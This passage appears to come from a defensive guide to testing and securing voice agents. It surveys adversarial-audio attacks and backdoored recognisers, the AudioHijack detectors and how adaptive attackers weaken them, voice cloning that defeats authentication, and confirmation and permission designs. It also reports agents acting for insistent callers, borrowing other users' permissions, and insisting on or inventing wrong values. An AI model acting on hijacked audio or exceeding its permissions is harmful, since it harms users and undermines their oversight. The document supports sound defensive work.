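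Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure on classifiers that recognise single spoken commands. Their attacks included an adaptive one that calculated gradients through the entire cleaning process. Accuracy on attacked clips was up to 20 percentage points higher with AudioPure than with adversarial training, in which developers train the model on crafted clips. Cleaning the waveform worked better than cleaning a picture of its frequencies.

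A single command is a much easier case than a payment request. A generative cleaner replaces damaged audio with plausible speech, so it might turn a damaged "fifteen" into "fifty". A tester should therefore measure the action error rate on ordinary speech with the cleaner on and off. Wang and colleagues warn that cleaning can also remove sounds other than words that an audio language model needs.

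### Guarantees from added noise

All these results depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Randomised smoothing instead gives a mathematical guarantee for any perturbation below a certain size. The program makes many copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes a vote. If a share p of the copies gives the winning answer, no perturbation smaller than

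R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result of the vote. Here σ is the typical size of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a perturbation is the square root of its summed squares. The formula leaves out the small uncertainty from using a limited number of copies.

Suppose σ is 100 units and 90% of the copies agree. Then R is 100 × 1.28, or 128 units for the whole recording. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over the 16,000 samples of a one-second clip, the guarantee covers a change of only about one unit per sample. The guarantee is sound, but most published attacks make far larger changes, and noise loud enough to cover those changes would hide the speech.

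Wu and colleagues ran AudioPure on the noisy copies before the vote, which should make more of them agree. Certified accuracy, the share of clips whose classification was both correct and guaranteed, was over 5% higher than with earlier methods. The target was again a single-command classifier. Voting is harder for full sentences because the transcripts of the noisy copies may all differ by a word or two.

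### Checking for a live speaker

Liveness detection tests whether a sound came from a person who is present or from a loudspeaker. It relies on physical differences between a vocal tract and a loudspeaker, not on perturbations being fragile, so it could block commands from a television, a replayed recording or a crafted song. Xu and colleagues class it among the few defences meant to protect a whole voice-controlled system instead of one layer.

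A voice identity check cannot replace a detector, since synthetic voices passed one in the *Light Commands* tests. According to Wang and colleagues, liveness checks may need enrolled users, special hardware or particular recording conditions, so a detection rate from one device is weak evidence of the rate on another. A tester can measure the rate on a given device by having users make requests in person, then replaying recordings of the same requests through several loudspeakers.

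A liveness check is useless for voicemails and uploaded files, which are all recordings. It would also pass a user whose natural voice triggers a backdoor, and it does not show that a live bystander has any authority over the agent.

### Defences against AudioHijack

Audio language models need their own tests because they may not produce a transcript to compare. Chen and colleagues tried five defences against their AudioHijack attack.

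| Defence | What the developer needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning examples in the prompt | Control of the prompt | Success usually fell by less than 7 percentage points |
| Self-review by the model | A second request to the model | 28% recall, 4% false alarms |
| Masking some audio tokens | Output probabilities | AUC 0.71 to 0.85 |
| WaveGuard's distortions | Output probabilities | AUC below 0.6 |
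| Attention patterns | The model's internal attention weights | Precision 0.98, recall 0.93 |

The warning explained the attack and gave an example of a normal exchange and a manipulated one. It helped more against planted refusals and phishing links than against the other misbehaviours. The attacker prepared the audio without the warning in place, so an attacker who adapted to the warning could probably do even better.

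In self-review, the model judged whether its own answer matched the user's request. It missed nearly all the attacks that made it refuse or claim to hear nothing, because such answers look like honest replies. It was better at catching attacks that produced openly malicious answers. An agent would have to finish this review before running any tool call.

Token masking hides part of the recording from the model and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. When the detector's threshold was set so that it missed attacks and wrongly flagged ordinary recordings at the same rate, that rate was between 21 and 36%, which would mean too many false alarms for most products.

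Chen and colleagues adapted WaveGuard to compare output probabilities instead of transcripts. It failed, and they suggest this is because WaveGuard's distortions don't remove a change disguised as echo. They tested rounding, resampling, filtering and linear predictive coding, but not Mel inversion, the version that had best resisted adaptive attacks.

The attention detector did best because it measures something the attack depends on. AudioHijack draws the model's attention away from the user's request and towards the recording. In every part of the model, the detector calculates the difference between the attention weights for the request and those for the recording, and a simple classifier uses these differences to identify attacks. Normally only a developer who runs the model can read these weights, so a customer of a hosted service would have to ask the provider to run the detector.

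Chen and colleagues then lowered the setting that controls how strongly the attack pulls attention. The detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points. This was still a mild adaptive test, because the attacker changed only one setting and, unlike the attacks on the two transcript detectors, did not add the detector's score to the loss. A determined attacker might reduce recall further.

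Recent detectors for audio language models seldom come with even that much evidence. Wang and colleagues found that researchers had tested most acoustic-stage defences on speech recognition, speaker verification or privacy tasks. Some newer filters, such as AudioGuard and SALMONN-Guard, examine audio directly, but they look for harmful content, which an injected request may not contain.

### A million inputs and a hundred attacks

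Precision depends on how common attacks are, and laboratory tests make them far more common than they are in normal use. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, r is recall and f is the false alarm rate, then

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

Suppose an agent receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks. The self-review detector catches 28 of the attacks and flags 4% of the other inputs, which is about 40,000 false alarms. Only about 0.07% of its alarms are real.

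The next table applies the same traffic to other detectors. The attention rows use false alarm rates of about 1.9% and 7.7%, calculated on the assumption that the test contained equal numbers of altered and ordinary recordings.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 28 | 40,000 | 0.07% |
| Attention patterns | 93 | 19,000 | 0.5% |
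| Attention patterns, adaptive attacker | 69 | 77,000 | 0.09% |
| Four recognisers | 100 | 400 | 20% |

The same detector that had a precision of 98% in the laboratory has a precision of 0.5% here. The four recognisers look much better, but their false alarm rate is based on one false alarm among 2,400 clean recordings. The 95% upper limit on that rate is about 0.2%, which would mean 2,000 false alarms and a precision of 5%. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues note that a recogniser for the public needs an extremely low false alarm rate, and they report no false alarms at thresholds that still caught nearly all non-adaptive targeted attacks. They tested 100 ordinary clips, so the true rate could still be 3%, or 30,000 false alarms in a million.

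For half of the self-review detector's alarms to be real, it could raise only 28 false alarms per million inputs. To support that rate, a supplier would have to test the detector on about 107,000 ordinary recordings without a single false alarm.

### Blocking or asking

In the self-review example, a developer who blocked every flagged input would stop 28 attacks but refuse 40,000 legitimate requests. Sending the alarms to staff is hardly better, because checking them would take about 670 hours at a minute each, and reviewers who find one real attack in every 1,400 alarms will soon stop looking carefully.

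Asking the user to confirm is much less disruptive, because a false alarm then leads to one extra question instead of a lost request. The agent can also ask only before actions that matter, such as payments. If one input in 50 leads to a payment, and alarms are no more common for payments than for other inputs, about 800 of the 40,000 false alarms would interrupt somebody. But the other 72 attacks raise no alarm, so a large payment needs confirmation whether or not the detector flags it.

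Blocking makes more sense where attacks are common or ordinary use is rare. If one in 100 messages to an executive's public voicemail box is an attack, the share of self-review alarms caused by real attacks rises to 6.6%. An agent that has no legitimate reason to make payments requested by voicemail can refuse all such requests without a detector.

Combining detectors helps less than it seems to. Suppose an alarm requires both self-review and token masking, with masking set to its best balanced threshold, where it has 79% recall and a 21% false alarm rate. If their errors were independent, adding masking to self-review would cut false alarms from 40,000 to about 8,400, but would also lower recall from 28% to 22%. An attacker who knows about both detectors can also account for both in a single search for audio that avoids the alarm. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found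 that combinations of weak defences for image classifiers still appeared weak.

Before setting a threshold, the tester should run the detector on the agent's ordinary traffic and count false alarms separately for each group of speakers, because detectors that compare transcripts are likely to flag people the recogniser already mishears.

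## Limiting what a misheard command can do

Detectors miss some attacks, and most don't check for ordinary mishearing. A developer therefore also has to limit the damage a wrong command can do, whatever caused it. The table lists six measures, roughly in order of how much they inconvenience the user, and applies them to "Pay Ann Lee fifteen dollars".

| Measure | The agent hears "fifty" | The agent picks Ann Leigh, or another Ann Lee | A television gives the order |
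|---|---|---|---|
| Check the values | Only if $50 is over a limit | Only if the other person isn't a saved payee | Only if the payee is unknown or the amount is large |
| Use the recogniser's confidence | Sometimes | No, because the names sound the same | No, if the speech is clear |
| Ask a question | If something makes the agent doubt the amount | If the agent notices both people and can tell them apart aloud | Only if the user is there to answer |
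| Read the request back | Yes, if the user listens | Only with a spelling or an account detail | Only if the user is there to object |
| Confirm on a screen or second device | Yes, if the user reads it | Yes, if it shows the account | Yes, if the user reads it |
| Refuse the action by voice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Checking the values

Before a call runs, an ordinary program can check each argument. It can require a saved payee, an existing account and an amount below a limit, and the user notices nothing unless a check fails. These checks address a common problem, since wrong values in otherwise valid calls were the largest group of speech failures that Laskar and colleagues found. They work best when a misheard value is unlikely to be valid. A random wrong international bank account number, for instance, passes the check-digit test only about once in 97 times. But the checks can miss a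 confusion between $15 and $50, which are both ordinary amounts, or between two saved payees named Ann Lee.

In *τ-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) measured how much it helps to check the values a voice agent records. Their agents made short calls to simulated customers to collect values such as names, dates and email addresses, and had to store each one exactly. An agent that worked in text passed all 200 tasks, so the voice agents' failures came mainly from speech. On calls that needed two or three values, checking each value immediately and letting the agent try again raised the share of fully correct calls from 64% to 82%. The experiment can't separate the effects of the check and the retry, and a real system often has nothing to check a new email address against.

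The agents did worst on medicine names, storing only about 2% correctly under all three test conditions (ordinary sound, heavy noise, and frequent interruptions). The names came from a closed list that the agents did not have. A program with the list could have rejected any name that wasn't on it. But it should not replace an unknown value with the nearest entry, which may be a different medicine or, for payments, a different payee.

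### Deciding when to ask

A recogniser's own uncertainty is a poor guide to its mistakes. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) tested how well it identified errors that a clearer recording would have fixed, using meetings and dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. When 70% of the flagged pieces of text had to be real errors, a standard uncertainty score found only 4 to 18.5% of the errors, while a scorer trained for the purpose found 10 to 49%.

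Alternative transcripts help a little more. If the recogniser's five best guesses include both "fifteen" and "fifty", the agent has a reason to ask the user which is right. Using a language model to decide on a transcript from the five guesses removed only 5 to 6% of word errors, although always choosing the most accurate of the five would have removed 27 to 28%. The language model often failed to identify the better transcript when it was on the list.

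An agent can get new evidence by asking the speaker to repeat words it may have misheard. Parashar and colleagues' program, PARDON, asks for only the doubtful words, quoting the words on either side of them. On the meeting recordings, this removed 16% of word errors when the reply came from a microphone close to the speaker, and 23% when a synthetic voice gave it. But PARDON interrupted roughly five times per minute, which few people would tolerate. A payment agent could ask far less often, because only a few words in each request matter. No real speaker answered these questions, however, and people may paraphrase instead of repeating. Repetition also can't distinguish homophones.

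PARDON weighs the cost of interrupting against the number of errors it expects to fix. An agent should count the harm as well, and ask when

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the value is wrong, H is the harm of acting on it, and C is the cost of the question. As an invented example, suppose a question costs the user ten cents' worth of patience and a wrong payment costs $20 to put right. Asking is then worthwhile whenever p is above 0.5%. Few recognisers can show that they are 99.5% sure of an amount, so the agent should confirm nearly every payment. If a wrong weather forecast costs five cents, asking is never worthwhile. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, uses a similar rule. It expects an agent to clarify doubtful names, codes and values before an irreversible change, but not before a simple lookup unless the lookup fails.

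Leaving the model to decide when to verify a value works badly. In *τ-Elicitation*, the GPT and Gemini agents verified about two thirds of the values they had got wrong, but also half of those they had got right. None of the agents verified more often when speaking with the caller whose voice it understood worst.

### Reading the request back

In a read-back, the agent might say, "I'll pay Ann Lee fifty dollars. Is that right?" Companies already use spoken approval for consequential actions. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) describes documentation from Yuma Voice AI in which the agent gets verbal confirmation before it changes addresses, cancels orders or issues refunds.

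When the agent reads a payment back, a user who listens will notice a wrong amount, but can't hear that the agent has selected Ann Leigh instead of Ann Lee unless it spells the surname. If two people are called Ann Lee, the agent has to add something that differs, such as the last four digits of the account.

Ray and Barres compared two groups of agents. One group chose when to verify values, and the other followed a fixed procedure of spelling or reading back, correcting and confirming. The procedure raised the share of values stored correctly by 14 to 31 percentage points under all three conditions and added 21 to 28 seconds to a call. Even with the procedure, the best agent stored only 54% of values correctly.

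Many errors survived because the agents failed to correct them, even though the simulated callers always objected to a wrong read-back and spelled accurately on request. When agents decided for themselves when to verify, they corrected only 24 to 37% of the errors they checked. Some agents insisted on the wrong value, and others invented a new one. Developers therefore have to test whether the agent corrects the value as well as whether it asks about it, and the agent should read the value back again after every correction.

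Text in the conversation history may make a misheard command harder to correct. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) reports that audio language models tend to follow written text when it conflicts with speech, even when instructed to follow the speech. If the history already contains "fifty" as text, the agent may keep that amount after the user says "No, fifteen." The program that holds the pending payment can reduce this risk by deleting the old amount before the agent asks again.

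The agent may also misspeak. A language model that compared the agents' audio with their intended words flagged a clear defect in 2 to 4% of utterances. The simulated callers did not depend on that audio, so the experiment probably overstates what read-back would achieve with people. The agent can read digits separately, as "five zero dollars", to make "fifty" harder to mistake for "fifteen". A program should take those digits from the pending tool call, rather than have the model generate them, so that the user approves the payment the agent is about to make.

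A spoken approval also has to pass through the recogniser. The misdirected Echo recording in Portland showed that a device can mistake part of a conversation between other people for a "yes". A tampered recogniser is worse. Krčo and colleagues trained one to add or remove "not" in one person's transcripts, and a similar backdoor might turn a refusal into an approval.

### Approval outside the conversation

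A button on a phone's screen avoids all of these problems with spoken approval, because sound from a television or voicemail can't press it. In the example, the screen should show "Ann Lee, account ending 4417, $15.00". The payment program should generate this text from the tool call, because a misdirected model could describe one payment and put another in the call. Any later change to the payee or amount should cancel the approval.

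The AudioHijack calendar attack by Chen and colleagues gives some evidence for requiring approval. It worked on Voxtral-Mini in only 59% of trials, largely because the model often responded with a request for confirmation and so made the tool calls in 63%. But nothing outside the model enforced confirmation, so most attacks still succeeded. If the email program had required a tap on the user's phone before sending anything, it would not have mattered whether the model requested confirmation. The team didn't test this safeguard, and it would still depend on the user reading the message.

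**Habitual approval.** If 98 of every 100 requests for approval are correct, the user soon learns to press "yes". With a share e of wrong requests and a chance q that the user notices, the share that gets through is

e × (1 − q)

At e = 2%, a user who catches nine errors in ten lets 0.2% through, while one who catches half lets 1% through. The tester can measure q by showing volunteers deliberately wrong payments in a trial account, at the start and again after several weeks. Asking users to confirm only payments, new payees and other serious actions should keep q higher than asking them to confirm everything.

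A short delay can replace some confirmation questions. For example, the agent can announce a payment, then hold it for a minute so the user can cancel it. This also helps people who correct themselves, since, as *Voice Agents* points out, the agent may have a tool call ready before the user finishes the sentence that justifies it. The delay doesn't help users who miss the announcement, and it is unsuitable for urgent requests such as unlocking a door.

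Blind users, drivers and people with a screenless speaker need a way to confirm a payment without looking at a screen. On a phone call, the agent can read out the spelling and account digits and ask the caller to press a key. At home, a phone's screen reader can speak the details while the user approves by touch. Drivers can postpone the payment until they have parked. These methods take longer, and developers should test them with the people who will rely on them, because falling back to a spoken "yes" would give those users weaker protection.

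### Refusing some actions by voice

Some actions are safest if the user can prepare them by voice but must finish them through another interface. These include adding a payee, raising a payment limit and changing the phone number that receives approvals, because an attacker who succeeds once could use the change to get around later checks. This burdens people who chose a voice agent because other interfaces are hard for them to use, so the list of such actions should be short.

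A voice agent needs fixed rules outside the model for refusing requests. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which an agent made an unauthorised change for an insistent caller. For cars, *From Intent to Action* (2026) labels a request as executable only if the required tool exists, the request is clear, the speaker has authority and the vehicle's current state permits the action. It also specifies which rule takes priority when several apply. A bank could use the same structure, with the account's state in place of the vehicle's.

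### Permissions by source

A developer can also give each sound source its own permissions. For example, the agent could make a payment when the user asks for it in live speech, but use a voicemail or video only to help answer questions, without acting on any commands in it.

Limiting what a misheard command can do is easiest when sources arrive separately. While the model summarises a voicemail, the surrounding program can remove every tool that sends, pays or deletes. The summary may still contain the caller's instruction after the program restores those tools, so it also needs to be labelled as untrusted. Wang and colleagues describe two defences for text that could help. StruQ trains a model to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, and Task Shield checks whether each tool call serves the user's stated goal.

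A single audio stream is harder to divide by level of trust. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that current models assign trust by message, ranking the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above a tool's output. A recording of a user talking over a television is a single user message, so the television's words get the same rank as the user's. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that these rankings have proved brittle in recent evaluations, even in text.

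*Piggybacking on Perception* tested 11 agents with sandboxed tools on the difficult case where malicious speech overlaps the user's. The attacks succeeded 69.1% of the time on average against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A defence that separates the voices and checks them for consistency did better than warnings in the prompt, but it raised more false alarms when many people were talking. The paper recommends combining such checks with user confirmation.

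*Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (2026) describes a stricter rule for wearable devices, which lets a tool run only if the person who started the session is speaking close to the microphone. This would exclude most televisions and bystanders, but the model has to judge from the sound who is speaking and how close they are, and crafted audio might mislead it. Models may also need help identifying the right person. In *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025), all the models got worse at distinguishing bystanders when they had no description of the main speaker.

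Two recent benchmarks have useful cases for testing these permissions. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), one person requests an action that another person controls. The agent should act if the second person has approved exactly that action, refuse if they have rejected it, and check with them if they are undecided. *DuplexAct* (2026) tests whether an agent avoids answering background speech or using it in a later reply. It scores speech and ignores responses of up to three words, so testers also have to check the tool log for calls the agent made without speaking.

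The program should take the requester's identity from the login session. *μ-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that serve several users, found that tool frameworks accept whatever identity the agent declares, without checking who is speaking. Agents often reached the right result by using another user's permissions. When the benchmark stopped counting those cases as successes, the scores of four agents fell by 11 to 24 percentage points.

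### Restricting data and tools

Limiting what an agent can read also limits what a caller can extract from it. The *Aegis* attacks on the identity check and on private data stopped working once Li and colleagues put an intermediary between the agents and the customer records, because an agent that can't see the security answer can't reveal it. The described procedure implies 50 calls per model, so the attacks' true success rate against any one model could still be about 6%.

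Restricted access was less effective against other attacks. Callers still gained extra privileges in 3 to 15% of attempts. They planted false instructions or records in 7 to 15%, a higher rate than with direct access for five of the seven models. The restriction limited what the agents could read, but not when they could use the tools that carried out callers' requests. A credit-limit tool, for example, needs its own rule about who may approve an increase.

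### Voice authentication

Voice authentication compares a speaker with a stored voiceprint. It can block a bystander or a presenter if it covers the whole request, but it cannot tell whether the speaker intended the command. The account holder still passes the check when the agent mishears "fifteen", when they are talking to somebody else, and when their voice triggers a backdoor.

Attackers can also imitate an authorised user's voice. In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), Kassis and Hengartner attacked a demanding voice check that asked for a random phrase, then tested whether the voice matched, whether a human had produced it and whether the words were correct. The attacker cloned the victim's voice from about 15 minutes of recordings and removed features that distinguish machine speech from human speech. This took about four seconds per attempt and required no knowledge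 of the system. With up to six attempts, the success rate reached 99% in the case most favourable to the attacker.

The team tested five voice-matching systems, including Amazon's commercial one, and 14 detectors of synthetic speech. The attack also worked over the phone network, and combining several defences weakened it without stopping it. These products may have improved since, but so have cloning tools. A voice match is therefore reasonable as one piece of evidence, for instance to decide when to ask more questions, but it shouldn't be enough to approve a large payment.

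### Deciding whether to release

Playing the wrong song and paying a stranger count equally toward the action error rate, so a release decision needs to weight errors by the harm they cause. In this hypothetical comparison, each version of an agent handled 1,000 requests.

| Error | Harm per error | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted lookup | 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Missed request | 2 | 20 | 10 |
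| Right payee, wrong amount | 50 | 3 | 4 |
| Payment to the wrong person | 200 | 1 | 4 |
| **All errors** | | **64** | **28** |
| **Total harm** | | **430** | **1,030** |

The new version makes fewer than half as many errors as the old one but causes more than twice as much harm. The difference between one wrong payee and four could be chance, so the tester should run many more payment requests before choosing a version. The most serious errors also need a separate limit, because otherwise a good score on lookups can outweigh them.

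The developer should fix these limits before testing and apply them to the worst-served group of speakers as well as to the average. The upper end of the plausible range has to meet the limit, not just the measured rate. For a test with no failures, the 3/n rule comes from setting the chance of n clean independent tests, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5%, where p is the true failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

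If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 1%. A claim of at most 0.1% requires 3,000 tests without a failure. One failure in n tests raises the upper limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developer promises 1% for each of five groups, each group needs its own 300 tests without a failure. Even a 0.1% failure rate would mean 100 wrong payments in every 100,000.

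Several requests from one person don't count as independent tests. If each person makes m requests and the results from the same person have correlation ρ, a common approximation divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten people making 30 requests each and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 tests count as about 77, and the limit rises from 1% to 3.9%.

The tests have to be rerun after every change to the recogniser, the language model, the prompt or the tools. Important requests also need several runs each time, because a request that passed once may fail the next time even without an update. When Ray and Barres ran the same 200 tasks three times with one agent under ordinary conditions, its total scores were similar (74.5%, 75.5% and 77%), but 86 of the tasks passed in some runs and failed in others.

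Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an agent will pass by luck. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests in a set. If a team makes small changes and repeats the set 14 times, it has roughly an even chance of at least one perfect result, even if none of the changes helped. Reporting every attempt shows readers how many tries that result took.

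### Why clean tests don't cover an attacker

The limit of 3/n applies to requests like those in the test, but an attacker doesn't choose sounds at random. Suppose that one sound in a million makes the agent pay a stranger. A test with 3,000 random sounds would include no such sound 99.7% of the time, and the conclusion that fewer than 0.1% of sounds cause a failure would be true. An attacker who found such a sound by testing a copy of the model could still send it every time.

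Security testers should report which methods they used, what access they had and how long they searched for attacks. "No successful attack in 200 hours with access to the model's weights" is useful evidence, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

A tester can check the limits on an agent's actions without finding a working attack. The tester skips the audio and sends the payment program the worst request that a hijacked model could produce, such as $5,000 to a new payee, followed by a false claim that the user approved it. The program should refuse. The tester then tries many small payments, a changed account number and a request under another user's identity. If the program enforces its limits in all these cases, the most an attacker can take is the amount the limits allow without approval, and the developer can decide whether that amount is acceptable.
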